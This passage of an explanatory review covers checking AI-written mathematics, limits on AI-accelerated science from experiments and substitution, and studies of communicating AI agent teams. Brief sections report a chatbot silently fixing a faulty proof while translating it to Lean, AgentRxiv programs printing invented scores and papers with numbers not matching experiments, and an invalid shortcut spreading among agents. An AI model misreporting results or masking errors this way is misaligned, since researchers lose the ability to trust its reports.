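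There are only scattered reports of checking, and no one appears to have published a count of how many manuscripts have been fully checked by outside mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, according to Infobae. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He would also like OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, to save others some wasted effort.

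The slow pace of checking is expected, since experts usually take months or years to accept a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family took one specialist a month to check, the whole collection would take 31 years of work, and some families have only a few people qualified to check them. The writing makes checking harder. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

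### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could do the checking too. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVerify, a filter that decides which AI-written solutions are worth an expert's time. One part splits a solution into pieces and lists everything that might be wrong with each. Another part decides whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. This works better than asking a model to judge the whole solution, because assessing a specific objection is easier than finding one.

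The benefit depends on how rare correct solutions are. If p is the share of solutions that are correct, r is the share of wrong ones that the filter rejects and f is the share of correct ones that it rejects by mistake, then the number of solutions an expert has to read for each correct one found is:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

If 1 percent of solutions are correct, an expert without a filter reads 100 solutions for each correct one. On research-level problems, OSVerify rejected 58 percent of wrong solutions while losing at most 5 percent of correct ones, which would reduce that number to about 45. A simpler method, in which the model judges each solution several times and takes a vote, would reduce it only to about 68. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, so stronger ones should do better. However, a filter that halves the expert's reading can't keep up with a hundredfold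 increase in output.

With stronger models, OSVerify also reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found a real mathematical mistake in every one, although the main conclusions survived correction. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by several leading AI models found no errors. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify then found an error that human reviewers had also missed. Repeated checks add little confidence if all the checkers tend to overlook the same things.

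### How far formal proof helps

Formal proof avoids this problem because a proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules, so fatigue and persuasion don't affect its results. With enough computing power, it can check a million proofs almost as easily as one. But as the Equational Theories Project found, someone still has to make sure that the formal version means what its author intended.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example of a chatbot correcting a proof while translating it into Lean. They wrote a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked a chatbot to translate the proof, the chatbot used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result. Someone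 who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might think the original proof was right.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The company published it in September 2026 as a written paper with a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. For example, one estimate in the paper assumes control of four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

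If so, the theorem counts as checked, but the argument people would read and build on does not. That matters because mathematicians often learn more from a proof's method than from its result.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This result concerns the worst case, and most ordinary theorems may be much easier to translate. Mistakes are still common. Mathematicians translated 50 theorem statements by hand for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) and reviewed the translations, but AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The mistakes have since been fixed, and nobody has found any more since the dataset's release. Careful checking can therefore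 reduce translation errors, and AI systems can do much of that checking.

A correct formal proof may also establish less than its announcement suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Physicists later released the Lean code. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. This disagreement is about the theorem's significance, which Lean can't check.

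### Fields without a verifier

Some results are easy to check without a formal proof. DeBardeleben describes a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any point can reach any other within a set number of steps. Anyone with a computer can confirm a new record by counting. Contributors replaced 192 records in the first nine months or so of 2026, in 80 of the table's 126 categories. AI tools probably explain much of this, although the historical records are incomplete. For problems like this, a population of agents can produce as many candidates as it likes, because rejecting bad ones takes almost no effort.

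Most fields have no comparable way to check results. Eigner and colleagues judge that software can check exact mathematical claims well, but can only partly check results that rest on numerical evidence, including most results from simulations and statistics. For instance, a statistics program can correctly calculate a result from the wrong group of patients, and its output wouldn't reveal the mistake. If a claim about the world needs new data, no software can confirm it without that data. Agreement between several AI systems doesn't help if they all misread the claim in the same way.

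DeBardeleben considers the objection that agents that can produce so many ideas should also be able to check them with little effort. He accepts this for checks that consist of reasoning, but reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

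## Limits set by experiments, equipment and sequential work

Agents that think faster than people can't make cells grow faster or collect more light with a telescope. Most research alternates between thinking and waiting for physical processes, so faster thinking speeds up only part of the work. The overall gain depends on how large that part is and on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments.

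### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If that part used to take up a share p of the total time and now runs s times as fast, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent on experiments. Agents that think 100 times as fast would finish the thinking in about a month. The experiments would still take a year, so the project would run about nine times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thinking it would take a year, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10 times. If thinking took up only half of the original time, the limit would be 2 times.

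This calculation assumes the faster thinkers run the same experiments as before. It also requires p to be a share of elapsed time, which can be very different from a share of the work or budget. A five-year study that needs one person to take measurements every month consists almost entirely of waiting, even if that person's salary is its largest cost.

### Faster agents and more agents

Suppose a problem has ten steps, each of which takes a month of thought and cannot start without the result of the previous one. Ten agents would need ten months to solve it, as long as one agent would, because only one can work at a time. A single agent that thinks ten times as fast would need one month.

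Adding agents helps more when each step involves a search. Suppose an attempt at a step takes a month and succeeds 10 percent of the time. A lone agent needs 100 months on average for the ten steps. Ten agents who all attempt each step and share the first success need about 15 months. But a million agents still need ten months, because each step takes at least one month. If they also thought ten times as fast, they would need one month.

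Faster or more numerous agents cannot shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time, but a larger population can run more experiments at once. If every drug takes ten years to test and laboratories start 100 times as many tests each year, the number of results per year stays the same for ten years and then rises 100-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue similarly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that fixed lags of a few years would delay a century's worth of progress in a decade, but not prevent it.

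Running many projects at once works best when they don't depend on each other. If a second generation of drugs has to build on the results of the first, the second generation adds another ten years. Running 100 times as many tests also takes about 100 times as many laboratories and volunteers, and thinking alone does not provide them.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied this kind of reasoning to biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. To predict what they could do, he asks how much a task gains from more intelligence when everything else stays the same, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. Something else may be the limit,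 just as another pilot doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes.

Amodei lists five things that could hold back very intelligent agents. The outside world moves at its own speed, and data may be missing. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and social constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, take time to satisfy or change. The laws of physics are fixed. He expects these limits to matter less over time, as agents find ways around them.

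His forecast depends on his view that more than half of all progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He believes more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

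Amodei argues that most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so agents could pursue many at once. He concludes that AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very skeptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and few work the first time.

CRISPR shows that a valuable idea can go unnoticed for decades, but Amodei chose the example with hindsight. Biologists knew many other odd facts about bacteria in the 1980s, and most of them never led to a major tool. Scientists who make repeated discoveries may also do so partly because early success brings them money and assistants. Amodei calls his figures guesses, and his company sells AI systems.

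A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought Amodei's forecast was too cautious because he gives no reason why AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei responds that AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make this matter less than people expect.

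### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Faster computers can speed up a simulation of a cell, but researchers still have to test it against real cells, which live at their usual pace. His later essay *The Thinkism Fallacy* adds that persistence and imagination often matter more than intelligence.

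Kelly and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Both reject the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days, and both expect AI to speed up discovery. They differ on how much of science is thinking, which Kelly suggests may be only a small part.

Some discoveries have come from existing data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected the medical literature on fish oil with that on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No publication had directly linked the two. More recently, the AI system AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and a public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

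These cases count against the strongest version of Kelly's argument, since people could still learn a great deal from data they already had. But doctors still had to test Swanson's hypothesis. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and few other questions in biology have such a large, clean dataset.

### The novelty bottleneck

Human decisions, as well as experiments, could be the slow part of research. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), Liang models people who direct AI agents. In the model, the agents handle routine decisions well, but in novel situations they can't tell what people want, so people have to decide. The novel share of the work therefore proceeds at human speed, however many agents there are.

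Liang uses the model to explain Amodei's forecast. If about 90 percent of scientific labor is routine, such as screening compounds, and 10 percent is a chain of insights that each depend on the previous one, then Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 10. At that limit, a century of biology would take ten years.

However, Liang does not measure the one-tenth share of work that is insight, and the ceiling depends on it. If insight makes up 5 percent of the work, the ceiling is a 20-fold speed-up, and if it makes up 20 percent, the ceiling is fivefold. The ceiling also assumes that routine work takes no time. Liang considers a tenfold speed-up of routine work plausible, but that would make research as a whole only 5.3 times as fast, and a century of research would take 19 years.

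Amodei also reaches his figure differently. He expects AI to supply the insights but to be slowed by experiments, whereas Liang treats insight as the slow part and leaves physical work out of the model. The agreement between their figures is therefore not evidence for either account.

The one-tenth share would stop being a fixed limit if agents could have the insights themselves. Liang acknowledges that an AI system could have a year's worth of successive insights in a few days if it thought 100 times as fast as a person. The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published seven months after Liang's paper suggest that AI systems can sometimes produce new results without a person deciding each step, at least in mathematics. Liang also expects the model to fail if agents learn to generalize from experience in the middle of a task, as people do.

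### Substituting thought for other inputs

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite data that put labor at about 70 percent of US spending on research and development, which gives a rough idea of how much of research is thinking. If the other 30 percent stood for time that nobody can shorten, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 3.3. But in the formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises total research input 25-fold, and there is no upper limit. The results differ because they depend on different assumptions about how well thinking can replace everything else.

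Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to equipment, and laboratories respond by using 2 percent more thinking relative to equipment, then σ is 2. A formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs:

R = (a · E^ρ + (1 − a) · T^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here T is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of everything else research needs, such as experiments and equipment. Both equal 1 at today's levels, and a is the share of spending that now goes to E. The result, R, replaces research effort in the ideas production function.

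When σ is above 1, more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and R can't rise above a^(1/ρ) unless E rises too. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^a · T^(1−a), which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula. When σ is 0.5, it becomes Amdahl's law.

The table shows how much research input rises if thinking increases and everything else stays fixed.

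| σ | Thinking 50% of spending: 100 times as much | Ceiling | Thinking 70% of spending: 100 times as much | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 | 15 | about 410 |
| 1 | 10 | none | 25 | none |
| 2.58 | 35 | none | 58 | none |

A σ slightly below 1 still imposes a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high and very hard to approach. In the third row, if thinking is 70 percent of spending, even a millionfold increase in thinking gets only halfway to the ceiling.

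### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones, who developed the growth model in which β is above 0, thinks σ is well below 1. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

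*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the CES formula to many tasks at once. If σ is below 1 and output is infinite in every task except one, total output equals the output of that one task. Automating most tasks therefore brings only moderate gains, and growth becomes explosive only when machines take over the last few.

One estimate, based on American economic history, is that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the same pace, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for the same tasks added little because the tasks people still did by hand limited total output.

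The estimate is preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a measurement they call "heroic". The estimate also concerns the production of goods and services, and research may be different, because a scientist who lacks one instrument can sometimes answer the question in another way, while a factory can't make a car without an engine.

### Computing power in AI research

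Economists have tried to estimate σ directly for AI research, where researchers do the thinking and the experiments are training runs that need computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each developer's ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

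Developers shifted heavily toward computing, and the simplest version of the model gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. But state-of-the-art AI models also grew much larger over the period, so an experiment close to full size needed far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

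Most of the table above lies between these two estimates, so they do little to narrow the range. The second is particularly fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that every developer always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a developer could run never changed.

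*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by the research organization Forethought, calculates that if σ is 0.83, unlimited numbers of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up progress in AI software about 30-fold at most while computing power stayed fixed. The essay quotes the research group Epoch, which knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. A more recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), assumes a σ between 0 and 1 for the tasks within AI research, but leaves the computing power that experiments need to future work.

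### Getting more from scarce experiments

Agents with abundant time to think could choose their experiments more carefully, so past spending may be a poor guide to what they would do. If 1,000 explanations of a result are equally likely, testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, ten experiments are enough. Not every problem allows such clean tests, and experiments with noisy results have to be repeated.

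Smaller experiments can also replace larger ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a training run at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the computing power for one full-size experiment is enough for 1,000 small ones.

Simulation can reduce the number of candidates that need a physical test. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow them to 40. The program then makes six, but has enough instrument time to test only two. Even if more agents proposed a million compositions, the program could still test only two.

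Using simulation to choose from a larger pool of candidates might yield better ones, but only moderately better. If the quality of the candidates follows a normal curve and the simulation ranks them perfectly, the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9. Real simulations have errors, and correcting them takes new measurements.

Automated laboratories speed up the experiments themselves. King helped create Adam, a robotic system that studied the functions of yeast genes. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs. Eve led to what researchers now call self-driving laboratories, which use the results of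 each round of experiments to choose the next.

A self-driving laboratory removes the time that samples and equipment spend waiting for people. If cells take a week to grow and people then take two weeks to analyze the results and prepare the next round, full automation makes the work at most three times as fast, because the cells still need a week to grow. DeBardeleben expects such laboratories to help most where researchers can standardize their specimens and procedures, and least in fields that depend on unique observations or very large facilities.

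Finally, research organizations can buy more of whatever is scarce. If research labor became almost free, an organization that now spends 70 percent of its budget on labor could spend nearly all of it on equipment and experiments. At today's prices, that would buy 3.3 times as much of both, so research input could rise 3.3-fold even if σ were zero. However, AI systems need expensive computing power, and equipment prices would rise if every laboratory bought more at once. Large facilities also take years to build.

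### Mathematics, software, drug trials and particle physics

In mathematics, agents can do almost all of the work on a computer. DeBardeleben cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs, scores them automatically and improves the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. A search like this needs no physical experiments, so faster agents and more agents both help until people have to understand the results or a proof needs many steps in sequence.

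Software is similar when a program's tests run in seconds, but testing an AI model may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. According to OpenAI's internal measurements, which DeBardeleben cites, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August 2026, and active experimenters were each running a record number of experiments. OpenAI had also added computing power, so these figures don't show how much the extra thinking contributed.

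Drug trials have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, but better ideas can still shorten them. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a trial of a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. He notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, though that case was unusually favorable because so many people were catching the disease that the benefit soon became visible. Testing a drug to slow aging might take decades unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome.

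Particle physics has the least to gain from thought alone. Amodei observes that physicists already have many theories and too little data to choose between them, and Kelly thinks physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. Agents could reanalyze old data or design a cheaper collider, but people or robots would still have to build it. A million agents would also have to share the data from that one collider.

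## What groups of communicating AI agents have achieved

Groups of AI agents allow a cleaner test of communication's effects than history does, because researchers can start the same agent on the same problem many times, letting some copies communicate and keeping the others apart. They cannot rerun the First World War to see what would have happened if journals had kept crossing borders. The comparison between agents is fair only if the isolated ones get as much time and computing power as the communicating ones, and several studies did not give them that.

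### Teams and isolated agents on the same task

In the most direct test so far, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of teams of identical, communicating agents with the best result from the same number of isolated agents. This is a demanding comparison because extra attempts help even without communication.

The teams had no leader and no assigned roles. Each agent had a private folder, and all of them could read and write a shared log. Before starting, an agent claimed a numbered slot, looked at what the others had claimed and declared a different approach. It posted any progress with enough evidence for others to reproduce the result. Shared records also listed scores and failed approaches. The instructions told agents to adopt a teammate's approach only if it had clearly scored better, and even then to keep one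 meaningful variation of their own. Park and colleagues wanted these rules to stop a team from settling too early on one approach, as fully connected human groups have done in laboratory games.

Park and colleagues first tested their teams on ARC-AGI-3, puzzle games of six to ten levels each that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules, the controls and the goal by experimenting. Using Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams of three solved 4.6 percent of the games, compared with 1.4 percent for the best of three isolated agents. Teams of five solved 8.0 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five isolated agents. The researchers calculate that it would take 13 isolated agents to match the team of three and 33 to match the team of five.

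The size of the teams' advantage is less certain than its existence. The five-agent teams succeeded in only four of the 25 games. They solved one every time and a second 65 percent of the time, although no isolated agent had solved the second in 64 attempts. They solved the other two 20 and 15 percent of the time, and isolated agents had solved each of those once in 64 attempts. The figure of 33 depends heavily on those two successes by isolated agents. If isolated agents had solved each of the two games twice, about 21 of them would have matched the team.

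Communication had a broader effect on partial progress. Teams of five got further than the best of five isolated agents on 18 games and less far on seven. In each of those seven, they trailed by less than one level on average. The average member of a five-agent team also did about as well as the best of five isolated agents on the benchmark's official score, which rewards using few moves.

Every agent had the same limit on moves in the game, but thinking and writing messages did not count as moves. By the end, teams had written nearly twice as many tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) as the same number of isolated agents, so their resources were not fully equal. The extra tokens alone don't explain the teams' better results, because the 33 isolated agents needed to match a team of five would write 4.9 times as many tokens as the team. On two games, Park and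 colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, and it still did worse than the team.

Communicating agents were behind isolated ones until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Five agents sharing one agent's normal allowance of moves did worse than a single agent using the whole allowance.

Park and colleagues note that newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on this benchmark. They deliberately used a weaker model to leave room for teamwork to help. On these games, using one more capable agent achieved far more than letting five weaker agents communicate.

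### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Park and colleagues then chose two tasks closer to engineering research. In one, agents wrote a program to pack polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares, like Tetris pieces) into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 test cases. The best published score was 0.894, which another research group had reached with four agents that also shared their discoveries.

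| Agents | Time limit | Best team result | Best isolated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, teams of three | 3 hours | 0.945 (20 teams) | 0.883 (60 agents) |
| Opus 4.6, teams of four | 72 hours | 0.922 (2 teams) | 0.893 (12 agents) |
| Sonnet 4.6, teams of four | 72 hours | 0.910 (2 teams) | 0.891 (12 agents) |

The three-hour comparison gave both sides the same number of agent-hours, since 20 teams of three contain 60 agents. In the 72-hour comparisons, the isolated side had more agent-hours, with 12 agents against eight. The highest score came from the shorter runs, and from Sonnet rather than the more capable Opus. Park and colleagues attribute this to luck, because they ran 20 of the short team trials and only two of each long one. All the scores in the table are the best of several runs, so they show what a team can reach rather than what is typical.

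Three agents produced the record score by improving one idea. The first proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its program was too slow to gain much. The second rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to compare every orientation of a piece. The third also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best isolated agent also thought of maximizing contact, but it did not get nearly as far with it in three hours.

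The other task was to make the smallest possible program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. A team of four agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the program down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The best of four isolated agents reached 3,160 bytes. The team trailed for about the first hour, then stayed ahead, even when Park and colleagues compared them at equal token counts.

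The team also beat what Park and colleagues call the best-known human solution, at 2,461 bytes. This is a weak comparison, because Park and colleagues produced that solution themselves by compressing one programmer's open-source model, and many people competing to make a small classifier might do much better.

The final classifier combined two lines of work. One agent had a design of 1,993 bytes, larger than the team's best of 1,970. The agent joined it to a teammate's method for the last stage of the calculation, and the combination beat both. None of Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups combined two lines in this way. The rule that agents must keep a variation of their own may explain this difference, but Park and colleagues did not test the teams without it.

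### Sharing results that a verifier has confirmed

Communication did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 practical tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer. Single agents completed 52.5 percent of the tasks, communicating pairs 60.7 percent and isolated pairs 62.4 percent. The difference between the two kinds of pair is only one or two tasks, and Park and colleagues ran few trials. The isolated pairs also had an advantage, because they succeeded if either agent's work passed the official test, while a communicating pair submitted one shared answer.

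Park and colleagues think the main reason is that agents lack a reliable verifier while they work. In the games, agents could see when they had completed a level, and in the packing and compression tasks they could ask for a score at any time. On Terminal-Bench, the official test runs only at the end. Agents can run their own checks, but these may cover only part of the task, so a pair of agents may not know which of two half-finished solutions to continue.

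They call the useful kind of communication "verified progress sharing" and explain it with a simple model. A task needs m improvements in sequence, and a verifier confirms each one. Let X_ij be the time that agent i would take to make improvement j. Then the time to finish is:

isolated agents: the smallest, over all agents i, of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im)

team: (smallest X_i1) + (smallest X_i2) + … + (smallest X_im)

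Isolated agents succeed only when one of them makes the whole sequence of improvements. In a team, a different agent can make each improvement, and all of them continue from there, much as the mathematicians did when they shared each correct step of a proof.

Suppose a task needs ten improvements, each takes one agent a month on average, and an agent is equally likely to succeed at any moment. One agent needs ten months on average. The fastest of five isolated agents needs about 6.6 months, and a team of five that shares each improvement needs two. If the task has only one step, or if nobody can confirm anything until the end, the team has no advantage over the isolated agents.

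The team also loses its advantage if everyone pursues the same idea after each success. If the five agents search so similarly that they do no better than two independent agents, they need five months. If they do no better than one, they need ten months, longer than if they had never communicated. So sharing verified progress requires agents that keep trying different things, as well as a reliable verifier.

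The verifier must also be sound. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that when 100 agents worked on mathematics problems in a Google DeepMind study, an invalid shortcut spread through their shared library in 27 minutes.

### Why copies of one model explore too little

Two copies of a language model that have read the same text assign the same probabilities to what they might write next. Their writing then differs only because of random choices and whatever each has read since. A large population of copies can therefore contain much less variety than one would expect from its size.

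Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of agents making the same choices. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. Agents who could write a short story about anything repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive and each agent could choose its own project, over half built one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

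Adding more copies fixes this only slowly. If each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of trying an unusual approach, there is only about a 10 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will try it. The copies may need different information, training or instructions before their numbers help them explore.

All the agents in these examples ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and developers, but it did not test this in its experiments. Mixing models may not be a simple solution. Park and colleagues cite one study in which larger groups of identical agents gained less than mixed ones, and another in which mixed teams performed worse than their best member even when they knew who that was.

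Communication can also reduce repetition. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) describes ASCollab, a network of 16 agents that searched public cancer data for new findings. Each agent had its own specialty and research style. The agents could invite each other to collaborate, and they reviewed each other's reports and published the better half in a shared archive. Agents in the comparison group had the same computing budget but could see only their own past work.

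An expert rated the 25 top-ranked findings from each group and judged the network's to be newer and better supported. Almost half of the isolated agents' top findings overlapped substantially with one another, so Liu and colleagues had to remove duplicates to get 25 distinct ones. The network's top 25 had no duplicates. The isolated agents had concentrated on a few genes, while the network had examined many more.

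The opposite happened when human players copied the leading solution. Incentives may explain the difference. ASCollab's reviewers scored originality, so an agent that knew about an earlier finding had a reason to look elsewhere. The virus game rewarded players only for the quality of their remedies, so they had good reason to copy.

However, the study did not test the network's findings in a laboratory, so they remain hypotheses. One proposed set of genes in kidney cancer partly matched a result that other researchers later published independently. That is encouraging, but it is one example from many reports. The expert's ratings were also partly subjective, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

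Even when agents hold different information, the group may not use it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four knew favored the worse option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36 percent. Agents either failed to mention what only they knew or gave it too little weight once the others agreed. A scientific community in which each researcher holds a small part of the evidence faces the same problem.

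### Agent laboratories that share papers and experiments

Sharing results matters more when experiments are expensive, because one agent's failure can save the others a test. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) designed a group of nine agents for this purpose. Three study past results and propose experiments, and the other six run those experiments. The agents criticize each other's proposals before using computing power to test them, keep a list of dead ends and form new teams when progress stalls.

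One of their tasks was to improve the training of a small language model. The group reached a level of performance in 34 experiments that took a single agent 65. When both started from a version that the group had already improved, the group made seven further improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent made none in 100. Each experiment used the same computing power, but the group used more tokens to think and talk. In fields where experiments limit the pace of progress, nearly halving their number could be well worth the extra tokens.

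Because the baseline was a single agent rather than nine isolated ones, this comparison can't separate the effect of communication from that of having more agents. Gao and colleagues tested communication more directly by removing parts of the system while keeping the experimental budget fixed. The table shows results for the complete group, for agents that shared results but could not comment on each other's work, and for fully isolated agents. Higher scores are better except in the last row.

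| Task | Complete group | No comments | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's effect on a heart protein | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting communication between cells | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The complete group won every time, but by very different margins. In language-model training, where every version started from a score of 0.998, the isolated agents made more than 70 percent of the complete group's improvement. On two of the four tasks, agents that shared results without discussing them did worse than agents that shared nothing. Seeing each other's results without criticism may have led them to converge too early. Or scores may simply vary a lot from run to run, in which case the small differences in the table mean little.

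In an earlier system, *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), automated laboratories could post whole papers to a server and read each other's work. The laboratories looked for better ways of prompting a small language model to solve 500 mathematics problems. The model initially solved 70.2 percent of them. Three laboratories that shared papers raised this to 79.8 percent, while one working alone raised it to 78.2 percent.

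The three laboratories wrote three times as many papers as the single laboratory, 120 for about $280 compared with 40 for $92. The best of 120 attempts will usually beat the best of 40 even if nobody communicates, so comparing averages is fairer. The three sharing laboratories averaged 78.7 percent, and another three working alone averaged 77.4 percent. The difference is six or seven problems out of 500, which is too small to mean much with so few laboratories.

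AgentRxiv also illustrates why shared results need checking. Some programs printed realistic but invented scores when the real experiment had failed, and some papers reported numbers that did not match their experiments. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before accepting a score. They suspect the automatic reviewer contributed to the problem because it favored papers with better results. The laboratories also occasionally duplicated each other's experiments because each could see the others' work only after it was finished.

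### When dividing the work makes groups worse

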